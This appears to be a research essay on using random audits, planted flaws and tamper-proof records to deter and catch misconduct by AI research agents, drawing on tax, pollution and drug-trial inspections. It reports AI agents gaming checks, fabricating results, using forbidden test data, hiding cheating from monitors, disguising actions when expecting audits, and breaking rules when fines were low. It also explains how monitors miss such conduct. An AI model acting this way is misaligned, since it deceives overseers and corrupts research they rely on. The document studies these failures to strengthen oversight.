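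The IAEA chooses its false-alarm rate before it tests the data and generally keeps it small, for example 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. A laboratory also has reason to fix the rate in advance, because an auditor who can set the threshold for flagging work after seeing the scores can always find one that clears a favored agent.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) analyzes an inspector who announces the test in advance. For any given false-alarm rate, the best test misses the fewest violations, and the inspector can work it out without knowing either side's payoffs. The agent's payoffs matter only when the inspector chooses the false-alarm rate. In equilibrium, the inspector picks the lowest rate at which the agent gains nothing by breaking the rule.

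In the rerun example, suppose the laboratory audits 15% of results and the penalty is nine times the gain. If it allowed a difference of 2.5 points, false alarms would fall to 0.6% of honest reports, and the laboratory would still deter the agent from exaggerating by three points. But the check would catch only 31% of two-point exaggerations, and an agent that gained almost as much from these would switch to them.

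False alarms also add up when auditors repeat a test. If an honest agent takes a monthly test with a 1% false-alarm rate, it has an 11% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. Avenhaus and Okada show that, under certain assumptions, inspectors can judge a test by the average time until it raises an alarm when early detection matters. With the 2.33-point limit and one rerun a month, that average would be 100 months for an honest agent and about 1.3 months for one that always exaggerates by three points.

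### The auditor's own incentives

The sensitivity of a check also depends on how hard the auditor tries. Suppose 1% of results are flawed and an auditor checks 50 a month. A careful auditor who notices 90% of flaws finds nothing in 64% of months. One who skims and notices only 20% finds nothing in 90% of months. A manager who receives an empty report therefore can't tell whether the auditor was careful or skimmed.

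Auditors may also have a reason to overlook violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of reported readings still falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

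Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings agreed with the agency's. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

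Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from a better choice of auditors. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, although the results suggest that linking pay to accuracy had an effect of its own. A laboratory could copy the cheapest change by not letting the team that runs a research agent choose the agent's auditor.

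The deterrence formula applies to auditors as well as agents. If a laboratory repeats 20% of checks, and a repeat always exposes skimming, an auditor who is caught has to lose at least four times what skimming saves. An auditor who skims a ten-hour check in one hour saves nine hours, so the penalty would have to be worth at least 36 hours of pay.

Repeating checks is a weaker way to catch careless auditors when flaws are rare. If the first auditor skims a sound result and passes it, the second will pass it too, and the repeat won't reveal the skimming. If a laboratory repeats ten of its 50 monthly checks and 1% of results are flawed, the repeats will include only about one flawed result a year. The Gujarat audits didn't have this problem because pollution varies, so an auditor who invents a reading is likely to get it wrong even at a clean plant. A laboratory can get the same benefit by asking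 auditors to record numbers from their own reruns instead of just "pass" or "fail".

A laboratory can also plant known flaws in copies of some results before sending them to the auditors. Duflo and colleagues describe a similar theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. If the auditors find 42 of 60 planted flaws in a year, their sensitivity for these flaws is about 70%, give or take 12 percentage points.

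Planted flaws also give auditors a reason to stay alert. In the two-player inspection game, checking an item was worthwhile for the inspector only if at least 5% of items contained a violation. If 1% of results are flawed, the laboratory can plant flaws in another 4% and give auditors the same credit for finding a planted flaw as a real one.

The auditors must not be able to tell planted flaws from real ones, and the laboratory has to keep the altered copies away from anyone who might use them. The measured sensitivity applies only to the kinds of flaw the laboratory planted. An agent that adapts will probably favor kinds that are harder for auditors to detect, so it is safer to treat the figure as an upper limit.

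### How well auditors find errors in AI research

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems audit other AI systems. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had research agents try to improve on published machine-learning methods. A separate inspection agent then read the logs and file changes from 48 runs. The researchers had altered six of these runs to help tune the inspection agent's instructions, planting cheating in some and making harmless edits to others. The inspection agent labeled 15 runs suspicious, and people who reviewed them found real cheating, such as fabricated results, in all 15.

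Each inspection cost about 59 cents, so a laboratory could inspect 1,000 runs for about $600. But the inspection agent flagged 16 runs for human review. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce more than 300 reviews, and auditors with 500 hours could spend only about an hour and a half on each. Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that the agent may also have missed some cheating, so its sensitivity is unknown.

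To measure sensitivity, researchers have to know where the errors are. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from a project by their own research agent, changed 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the altered claims. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect auditor. The audit agent scored 0.965 with the project's full records and 0.268 with only the report.

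Good records also have to be easy to follow. Auditors using the same model did worse on the records of two other research agents. In one case, only three of six audits caught an inflated figure, because the main summary pointed to another file for the true figure instead of stating it. A laboratory may be able to raise sensitivity, without taking more of the auditors' time, by telling its agents how to organize their records.

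Half of the claims in the test were false. If false claims are much rarer in ordinary use, most alarms could be mistaken despite the high score. An F1 of 0.965 could mean, for example, that the audit agent finds 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of sound ones. If only 1% of claims were false, about four out of five of its alarms would then be mistaken.

Queen and colleagues also tested human reviewers. Eight people had an hour each to find planted errors in a paper about one of the agent's projects. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the project's records and an audit agent to question about them. Reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for those without it. Fourteen of the 33 problems they reported matched a planted error, compared with one of 21 in the other group. Some of the remaining reports may also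 have been correct, since the paper could have contained errors that weren't planted. The groups were very small, and the more successful one had the project's records as well as the audit agent, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The audit agent also helped uncover a serious flaw that nobody had planted. The research agent had downloaded test data it was not supposed to see. Queen and colleagues restored a copy of the project saved before the download, tightened the controls and reran the later work.

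In both experiments, Queen and colleagues altered the written claims after the research was finished, so the records still contained the correct figures. An auditor could find the errors by checking the claims against the records. If an agent makes an unfair comparison from the start, the claims and the records will agree, and the auditor has to notice that the experiment was badly designed.

Deliberate flaws in the research itself seem much harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. They fully identified 17% of the flaws, while the best AI model fully identified 32%.

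A laboratory that estimates a check's sensitivity from the wrong kind of test could underestimate how many checks it needs. With a deterrence threshold of 10%, a sensitivity of 96.5% would require about 104 checks per 1,000 results. If the check caught only 20% of the flaws its agents choose, the laboratory would need 500.

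## What an AI research agent has to lose

Audits deter only if getting caught has a consequence that the audited party acts to avoid. For taxpayers, the law sets that penalty. A research agent has no money to pay a fine, and it may not remember a task after it ends. If a failed check only means that the agent has to redo the work, the penalty f is zero and the deterrence threshold g/(g + f) is 100%.

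The argument that audits will deter an agent as they might deter a taxpayer has four premises:

1. The agent changes its behavior in response to the consequences it expects.
2. The laboratory can impose a consequence that the agent tends to avoid.
3. The agent knows the audit rate or learns it.
4. The agent expects to be around when the consequence arrives.

Taxpayers meet these premises only partly. Many don't know the audit rate, and the deliberate evaders in the Danish audits hardly responded to being caught. An agent doesn't always have to meet all four, because audits could change its behavior through different mechanisms.

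| Route | What the laboratory does | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Training on audit results | Lowers the reward for work that fails a check, which makes similar work less likely | Enough accurate audits to train on |
| Consequences the agent reasons about | Tells the agent about audits and penalties before it starts work | All four premises |
| Replacement or restriction | Withdraws the model, or takes away some of its tools or independence | The agent acts to avoid this, or the laboratory has a better model to use instead |

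Kolt (2026), writing about the law of agency, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Experimental results are more mixed and depend heavily on the model.

### Agents that weigh a stated fine

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state rule required certified suppliers. Breaking it saved $2,400, because the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

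The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance by one model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when audits were likely and the fine was $7,200. These results roughly match the threshold formula. With a fine of $2,400, a company that gets caught ends up no worse off than if it had complied, so breaking the rule pays at any audit rate below 100%. With a fine of $7,200, breaking the rule pays only if the audit rate is below one-third.

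Other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, followed the rule almost regardless of the fine. A laboratory that announces a weak penalty to such an agent could do harm if an update later makes the agent more calculating. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials and could be off by about ten points either way, but Gemini's drop is far larger than that.

The fine in this experiment fell on the company, and the models were weighing the company's costs as instructed. So the experiment supports the premise that some agents respond to expected consequences, but it doesn't show that they have anything of their own to lose.

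Promising a model a reward may have little effect. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) found that describing incentives in the prompt made no detectable difference to how often two models completed their tasks across 240 runs. Allocating more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. Su measured task success rather than rule-breaking, so threats might still deter models from breaking rules.

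Incentives can also affect language models and people in opposite ways. Career and financial incentives pull human auditors toward a client's position, but in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), language models acting as auditors yielded less when offered an inducement. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tried different forms of oversight on three models that set prices. A veto worked best on one model and a request for revision on another, while the third kept its prices too high under every form of oversight. A laboratory therefore has to test its own agent and retest it after each update.

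Agents may also know the audit rule without working out what it implies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five models to report how much each factor in a problem had influenced their answers. An auditor checked some of these reports. Under one rule, the auditor was more likely to check a factor that the model called important, and errors in the auditor's measurements lowered the score even for honest reports. A model could therefore score best by claiming that no factor had influenced its answer.

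When the researchers listed the expected score for every option, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide the important factors. They switched to telling the truth when the checks no longer depended on what they reported. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the rule. To deter agents like these, a laboratory would have to state the expected loss from a violation as well as the audit rate.

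Research agents do game the checks on their work. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports gaming in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrow ones. Agents told to evade review eventually did so in 40.5% of cases when they received detailed feedback and 20.3% when they received only a rejection. Telling agents not to game a task may prevent much of the gaming they do unprompted. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments at Meta in which agents rarely gamed a task when the instructions forbade it. Such an instruction is easy to try before setting up penalties.

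### Training on audit results

Audits can change an agent's behavior through training, even if the agent knows nothing about them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned high rewards. If failed audits lower the reward, training can make the model less likely to produce the kinds of responses that fail, even if it doesn't know the audit rate, remember a penalty or expect a future.

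*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) tested random audits in this kind of training on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. An inexpensive automatic grader scored every answer. In an audit, a better grader's score replaced the first one, and the answer also received a fine if the first score had been much too high. The researchers varied the audit rate but kept the average fine the same.

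Rare heavy fines deterred less well than frequent light ones, though under the threshold formula they should work equally well. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with audits of 2% of answers and a fine of 50, and 71.4% with audits of 20% and a fine of 5. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how training works, since a few answers dominate each adjustment to the model when fines are rare and very large.

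Even the 2% audits added up to about 6,100 over the training run. A laboratory that can do 50 human checks a month would need ten years to do that many. It could instead use its human checks to test and correct an automatic grader, then train on the automatic grades. But the agent would learn to satisfy the grader, even where the grader is wrong.

A grader that misses some cheating can also train an agent to hide it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models this with an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, hide its cheating, or report that a task is impossible. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1, and that the agent loses 0.3 for the effort of honest work, 0.05 for cheating, and another 0.1 for hiding the cheating. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and the agent earns nothing if caught.

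Open cheating is then worth 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average, and hidden cheating is worth 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. Honest work is worth 0.70 if the task is possible and nothing if it isn't. The agent therefore does best to cheat secretly when it sees more than about a 21% chance that the task is impossible, and to work honestly otherwise. The monitor raises fewer alarms than before, so the penalty appears to have worked.

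If losing the reward were the only penalty, the monitor would have to catch more than 85% of hidden cheating on impossible tasks to stop it. A large enough extra penalty could also work, but the laboratory can't tell how large it must be without knowing how much hidden cheating the monitor misses, and it can't learn that from the monitor's alarms.

Hochberg cites an experiment in which researchers penalized a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. OpenAI cites the same risk, that penalties teach a model to hide its intent, as its reason for leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training example.

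Hochberg recommends either closing the loophole, so that cheating earns nothing even if undetected, or rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, the reward for a report would have to exceed 0.55, more than half the reward for success. The laboratory would also have to check some of these reports, or the agent might give up on difficult tasks it could have done. In research, rewarding honest reports would mean giving a well-documented negative result a large share of the reward for an improvement.

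### A solver and an auditor trained together

The auditor can learn during training too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) treats training as an inspection game between two AI models. One model, the solver, produces an answer, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to send it for a full review.

The solver receives a reward r_A if its answer passes the review or nobody reviews it, and a lower reward r_M if the answer fails. It also gains Ω (omega) from a misaligned answer, such as a confident guess that turns out to be wrong. This stands for the tendency of ordinary training to favor persuasive answers. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for sending a good one to review, and pays r_audit for every review. In equilibrium,

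share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The audit rate is the deterrence threshold in different notation, with Ω as the gain g and r_A − r_M as g + f. If Ω is 1 and r_A − r_M is 10, the auditor reviews 10% of answers. If a catch adds 20 to the auditor's reward, a review subtracts 1 and a false alarm subtracts nothing further, 95% of answers are good. If each false alarm subtracts another 4, the share of good answers drops to 79%, because the auditor is then willing to review only when errors are more common. As in the penalty paradox, a harsher penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate but doesn't change the share of good answers.

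Agarwal and colleagues also allow for honest mistakes and unreliable reviews. Let ε be the chance that an answer turns out the opposite of what the solver aimed for. The audit rate is then

Ω / [(1 − 2ε)(κ_tp − κ_fp)(r_A − r_M)],

where κ_tp is the sensitivity of a review and κ_fp is its false-alarm rate. If these are 80% and 5%, and ε is 10%, the audit rate in the example rises from 10% to 16.7%. Honest mistakes make deterrence more expensive because an agent that tries to do good work still fails some reviews, so it gains less by trying.

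Models in training may never settle at the equilibrium, because they don't calculate it. They move gradually toward whatever currently earns more, so they can keep cycling, as in the two-player inspection game, where compliance leads the inspector to cut back and violations then return. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in general, no fixed pair of behaviors is stable and training does not reliably move the two models toward the mixed equilibrium.

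They therefore change the rewards during training. In each round, a controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains the solver and then the auditor, and measures the results on separate problems. A correct answer that the auditor accepts scores 1, an error it catches scores 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3, and a missed error −1.

The controller picks a set by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each set, centered on that set's average score, and chooses the set with the highest number. The numbers vary more for sets it has rarely tried, so those are still chosen sometimes. Older scores count for less, because the same rewards may have a different effect on models that have since changed.

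Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a programming model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either let the program pass or wrote a short test meant to expose a bug. With the adaptive method, wrong programs, which the researchers call hallucinations, fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses over 80 rounds. With fixed rewards, or with only the solver in training, they ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the adaptive method's hallucination rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for a solver trained on a simple right-or-wrong reward.

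Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. The adaptively trained solver solved fewer of the 400 new problems than the one with the simple reward. It also did worse than the untrained model on the researchers' scoring system, because it declined so often. When they trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost everything. A laboratory that rewards negative results should watch for the same behavior. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of the differences could be luck.

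The experiment shows that rewards based on what both models do can make a small model more selective. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean that training makes some behavior more likely, not that the model thinks about rewards. The experiment therefore can't show whether a research agent would behave better because it expected an audit.

It also avoided the problem of a limited audit budget. The researchers ran every program against a set of tests, so the audit rate was effectively 100% and training could penalize errors that the auditor had missed. Few research results come with such tests, and a research agent makes hundreds of choices before it has anything to submit.

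For work without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The draw is private, so neither model can predict which answers the judge will review. An error found in a random review can count against both models, so the auditor can't do well just by passing everything. *Blindfold* (2026) cites work by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden showing that random oversight can't deter an agent unless the draw is private.

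### Replacing or restricting a model

A laboratory can respond to a failed audit by withdrawing the model or limiting what it may do. As with history-dependent audits, this deters the agent only if it cares about later work. Suppose the agent gains 1 from a violation that goes undetected. If it is caught, it gains nothing and loses access worth 1 a month, starting the next month. If it gives each month 90% of the weight of the month before, the lost access adds up to 9 and the deterrence threshold is 10%. If it gives later months no weight, the lost access doesn't matter to it and the threshold is 100%.

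Similarly, in Su's model, an agent with a lasting identity and memory can have reason to keep making an effort. Replacement is the extreme case in which the future counts for nothing. A copy that starts each task without memory and stops when the task ends is close to that extreme. It might still act to protect the project or the model's later use, but a laboratory shouldn't assume so without testing.

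It may not want an agent that acts to stay in service either, because such an agent has a reason to hide flaws as well as a reason to do honest work. Su says that this kind of incentive scheme has to limit self-preservation. Agents can also hide what they have done because they expect an audit. Hochberg describes a security test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that someone would audit their records, and some of them disguised part of what they had done. The incident doesn't show that earlier penalties had taught them to do this.

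Replacing models that do badly in audits can also improve a laboratory's agents, even if the audits deter none of them. But this favors concealment too. Suppose two models each produce flaws in 10% of their results, and checks find 80% of one model's flaws but only 10% of the other's. In 50 checks of each, the auditors will find about four flaws from the first model and probably none or one from the second. The laboratory will then keep the second model, even though its results are flawed just as often.

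Restricting an agent's access is more dependable as a safeguard than as a deterrent. An agent that can no longer change the evaluation code or delete logs can do less damage, whether or not it cares about losing access.

### What one caught copy reveals

Copies of one model are more alike than separate taxpayers are, so a laboratory that catches one copy can learn about many others, while a tax office that catches one plumber learns little about the next. Suppose 50 of 1,000 results contain the same error, training on the test data. Fifty random checks will probably include at least one of these results, but on average only two or three. If 50 separate taxpayers had made the errors, the auditors would miss the other 47 or so. Because the copies make the same error, the laboratory can write a program that searches all 1,000 results for it, then correct the model once.

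This works only if the flaw leaves a recognizable pattern and the copies behave alike. Agents that work together can develop different habits. According to Import AI's *DeepMind’s cheating math agents; populist AI policies; and Forethought theorizes a nightwatchman* (2026), 100 agents that Google DeepMind set to work on mathematics problems split into cheaters and non-cheaters. Finding one honest copy is therefore weaker evidence about the rest than it would be if all copies behaved alike.

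### Agents that recognize a test

Laboratories also test agents on invented tasks, but an agent may behave well only when it recognizes the test. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines what happens if the agent can't tell a test from a real task. The uncertainty could lead a misaligned agent to behave well on both, or to reveal itself by misbehaving in a test.

If the penalty is nine times the gain, tests have to make up 10% of the tasks that look real to the agent. If the agent can't recognize any tests, the laboratory needs ten for every 90 real tasks. If the agent recognizes four out of five, the laboratory needs 50 tests for every 90 real tasks to leave ten that it doesn't recognize. Tests would then make up more than a third of the agent's work.

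Audits of finished work largely avoid this problem. With a private draw, the agent has no test to recognize while it is working.

### When one flaw is enough

A taxpayer who files a false return gains at most the tax evaded, and the fine usually grows with that amount. A research agent might need only one false result to get a bad method adopted or an unsafe model released. If the gain is 100 and the largest penalty the laboratory can impose is 9, the deterrence threshold is 100/109, or 92%, so the laboratory might as well check every such result.

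A single flaw can also be hard to find within one piece of work. Li and colleagues collected records of 169 research runs that contained gaming. The median run had 264 commands, and the median number of gaming commands was one. The researchers had inserted the gaming in 128 of the runs, so the number of gaming commands partly reflects their choices. The best AI monitor they tested had an F1 score of about 0.65 at identifying those commands.

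### Audits without deterrence

Even if none of these routes changes the agent's behavior, audits can still catch flaws before anyone uses the results. Work on overseeing untrusted models also assumes a fixed budget of human audits.

An agent may act strategically even if no penalty deters it, so the laboratory should keep its random choice of items to audit private. The laboratory can still use the policy that equalizes expected losses between items, because that policy doesn't depend on a penalty.

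If audits don't deter an agent, they protect the laboratory only from the flaws they find and any others it can trace from those. The laboratory then has more reason to focus its audits on results that could do serious harm, and to not use those results until someone has checked them. For example, if an auditor finds a flaw in the training data after the training run has started, it may be too late to save the cost of the run.

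## Setting an audit budget for AI research: a worked example

Suppose a laboratory's agents deliver 1,000 results a month and its reviewers have 200 hours to check them. A check takes four hours and finds 60% of the flaws in a result. The reviewers can make 50 checks, so the audit rate is 5%. Their chance of catching any particular flaw is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. These numbers are invented, but a laboratory could estimate its own by timing its reviewers and planting known flaws.

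To deter an agent that gains 1 from an undetected flaw, the penalty f must satisfy 0.03 ≥ 1/(1 + f), which makes it about 32 times the gain. Few laboratories could be sure of imposing a penalty that large. Wang and colleagues also found that rare, heavy fines worked worse in training than frequent, light ones.

The protection the 3% gives depends on how many results the agent has to corrupt. If one is enough, the agent goes uncaught 97% of the time. If it needs 20, the reviewers catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

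The 46% chance of catching at least one flaw helps only if one discovery ruins the whole scheme. Reviewers catch an average of 0.6 flaws out of 20, so if they only correct what they find, the agent keeps more than 19 on average. If they reopen all the related work and reject the conclusion, a penalty of 1.2 times the agent's total gain is enough to deter it.

Sometimes a single flaw is enough to undo a study's finding. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) describes a large trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in which one site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the trial no longer showed that the drug significantly reduced deaths.

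### One change at a time

Suppose the laboratory bases its decisions, such as which method to adopt or whether to release a model, directly on 100 of the 1,000 results. The table shows what happens when the laboratory changes one part of its plan.

| Plan | Chance of catching a single flaw | Chance of catching at least one of 20 | Penalty that deters a single flaw, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
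| 50 four-hour checks, random across all results | 3% | 46% | 32 |
| 400 hours instead of 200 | 6% | 71% | 16 |
| 25 eight-hour checks that find 90% of flaws | 2.25% | 37% | 43 |
| All 50 checks on the 100 decisive results: flaws there | 30% | over 99% | 2.3 |
| All 50 checks on the 100 decisive results: flaws elsewhere | 0% | 0% | no penalty is enough |
| 40 checks on decisive results, 10 on the rest: flaws in decisive results | 24% | over 99% | 3.2 |
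| 40 checks on decisive results, 10 on the rest: flaws elsewhere | 0.7% | 13% | 149 |

Doubling the audit hours doubles the chance of catching a single flaw. But if the agent can manage with ten corrupted results instead of 20, its chance of being discovered is 46% again, which cancels the effect of the extra hours.

Four-hour checks do better than eight-hour ones unless the agent learns what the shorter check misses. If the four-hour check finds only 20% of the flaws the agent chooses, the chance of catching one falls to 1%, and the eight-hour check does better.

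The agent can evade a plan that moves all 50 checks to the decisive results, even though that plan follows the principle of allocating checks by harm and looks like the best option by far. The agent leaves those results alone and corrupts something they depend on, such as a dataset, shared code or a rival method's score. A reviewer who checks a decisive result then finds that it follows correctly from its inputs.

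Spreading ten checks at random across the other 900 results lowers the chance of catching a flaw in a decisive result only from 30% to 24%. If 20 of those 900 results are flawed, the reviewers have a 13% chance each month of finding at least one of the flaws. If the agent corrupts 20 of them every month, the reviewers have about an 80% chance of finding a flaw within a year.

The laboratory can also trace each decisive result back to its inputs and add them to the list. If the 100 results draw on 60 shared inputs, 50 random checks across the 160 items have about a 19% chance of catching a flaw in any given item, assuming reviewers check inputs as well as they check results. Untraced inputs still get no checks, so tracing doesn't replace random checks.

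### Making the agent corrupt more results

A laboratory can make a single flaw less useful to the agent by acting on a claim only when several results support it, but how much this helps depends heavily on how the laboratory combines the results. Suppose five experiments compare a new method with an old one, and the new method is no better. If the laboratory averages the five results, the agent can raise the average by two points by reporting a ten-point gain in one experiment. The apixaban trial had a similar weakness, since it pooled patients from many sites and one site could change the overall result.

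If the laboratory uses the median instead, the agent has to corrupt three of the five results, and random checks at the original rate have a 9% chance of catching at least one. If all five must show the gain, the agent has to corrupt all five. The chance of catching at least one then rises to 14%, and the penalty needed for deterrence falls from 32 times the agent's gain from cheating to about six times. Requiring all five to agree will also reject some true claims, because an honest experiment can fail by chance.

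This calculation assumes that the five experiments were already among the 1,000 results. If the laboratory instead asks the agent to run every experiment five times, there are 5,000 results and still only 50 checks. The reviewers then have a 0.6% chance of catching any one flaw and a 3% chance of catching at least one of five, the same chance the laboratory started with.

Extra runs help more when the agent doesn't control them. Suppose a separate team repeats the 100 decisive experiments with its own code. The agent can't corrupt the repeats, so a false claim will usually fail to replicate, and a program can detect the disagreement without using any reviewer time. If 5% of honest results also fail to replicate by chance, the reviewers have to investigate about five false alarms a month, which takes 20 hours, or a tenth of their budget.

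The agent can respond by corrupting something all the runs share. If every replication uses the same contaminated test set, the agent again needs only one flaw to produce five false results that agree. The replications therefore have to differ in whatever the agent could have touched, including data and evaluation code. Using a different model for the repeats would also help, since copies of one model may make the same mistake without coordinating.

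### Records the agent cannot edit

Checking an agent's numbers against the computing cluster's log, as tax offices check returns against employers' reports, can do more than extra audits. Suppose a program does this for every result and finds 90% of the wrong numbers. Reviewers who spent 4,000 hours checking all 1,000 results would still find only 60%. With the program, a penalty of one-ninth of the gain is enough to deter an agent from reporting wrong numbers.

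The laboratory can also recompute the score. If the agent has to hand in the trained model along with its score, the laboratory can test the model on data the agent has never seen. This takes computing time but few reviewer hours, and it exposes an inflated score even if the agent's own logs match it.

The agent responds by choosing flaws that can't be found by checking the records, such as an unfair comparison whose scores it reports accurately. Reviewers still have to look for those. If software verifies the numbers and each check takes reviewers three hours instead of four, they can make 66 checks instead of 50, but the chance of catching a flaw rises only from 3% to 4%.

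Records also lose most of their value if the agent can change or delete them. *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* relays a warning that researchers can easily alter the raw data from microscopes and other common laboratory devices, often because the output is an editable spreadsheet or image. Seife describes a trial of another anticoagulant, rivaroxaban, in which inspectors found that records had been systematically discarded. The cluster should therefore write its logs to storage that the agent can read but not edit or delete.

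*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the medical journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. They found false data in 44% of the trials and judged that 26% contained fabricated data. The trials were all submitted to one journal, so the rate elsewhere could be very different. According to the article, fabricated patient data can also look statistically plausible, which is a reason to prefer records made by someone other than the party being audited.

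People who work near the research are another source of information that the researcher doesn't control. The National Academies' *Misconduct in Science* lists who brought the allegations in 24 cases that the US health department recorded around 1990. A supervisor, colleague, collaborator or more junior member of staff did so in 22 of them. Such lists leave out misconduct that colleagues couldn't see, but a laboratory could still give its engineers an easy way to report suspicious work and ask other agents on a project to report it too. The laboratory would have to test whether copies of one model would report each other.

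The claim that outside records help more than extra audits is partly an analogy when applied to research agents. The Danish tax data support it, but they cover people and their wages. Queen and colleagues' audit agent also did much better with full records, but the errors it looked for were planted after the work was finished. Neither study tested an agent that could adapt to both the records and the audits.

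### Audits of human research

Since the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has inspected the doctors and scientists who run drug trials. Its inspectors visit a trial site for several days, check whether the staff followed the protocol, and may compare hospital notes with the data the site sent to the trial's sponsor. GAO counted more than 2,200 clinical investigators whose work the FDA inspected between fiscal years 1977 and 1987.

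The reported results of these inspections vary widely. *Policing Research Misconduct* (2015) cites routine audits from 1977 to 1990 that found flaws in 10% to 20% of studies and serious misconduct in about 2%. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of clinical investigators* (2014) covers 9,481 inspections up to 2009 and reports some deficiency in almost 89% of the routine ones, though only 3.9% of all the inspections led to official action.

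Results from more recent inspections look much better. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) covers 2,836 routine inspections from 2017 to 2023. The FDA saw no need for action after 81.2% of them and took official action after 0.3%. The share of sites that received a written list of objections fell from 23.5% to 10.4% over the period.

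The counts probably differ partly because a deficiency can be anything from an inadequate consent form to an invented patient. A laboratory that wants to compare its audits over time should therefore record how serious each flaw is. The recent decline is also hard to interpret. Electronic records and better training may have improved compliance, as McGuire and colleagues suggest. But the FDA normally announces routine inspections in advance and chooses sites by risk, so the figures don't show how common problems are across all trials. They also don't measure deterrence, because they cover only the sites that inspectors visited.

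For the effect of audits on a whole research system, the closest thing to evidence is a simulation. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, modeled 100 competing laboratories. Each chooses how much effort to put into a hypothesis. A laboratory that makes less effort tests more hypotheses and publishes more positive findings, but more of them are false. With effort e on a scale from 1 to 100, the chance of declaring a false hypothesis true is

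0.8 / (1 + 0.2e).

The error rate is 5% at the starting effort of 75 and 67% at the minimum effort of 1. In every round, an old laboratory closes and a copy of a productive one, with the same level of effort, replaces it. In 99.8% of the simulations without audits, low-effort laboratories multiplied until the error rate reached its maximum.

Barnett and colleagues then added random audits of laboratories that had published at least 50 papers. The auditors checked a laboratory's whole record and closed the laboratory if its error rate was in the worst third. The audited laboratory also increased its effort by 5 points, as did its "parent" and "children". Auditing 1.35% of all papers prevented the collapse in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

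Those percentages are much lower than the 5% in the worked example, but they depend on the assumption that laboratories respond. When 1.35% of papers were audited and effort didn't increase, the collapse was avoided in only 0.4% of simulations. It was avoided in 5.3% if the audited laboratory improved but its relatives didn't. Audits worked in 90% of simulations even when they closed no laboratories. When every laboratory began at an effort of 50 or less, auditing 1.35% of papers never worked. The simulation shows what audits could achieve if people react to them. It doesn't test whether people would react, and it doesn't include attempts to game the audit.

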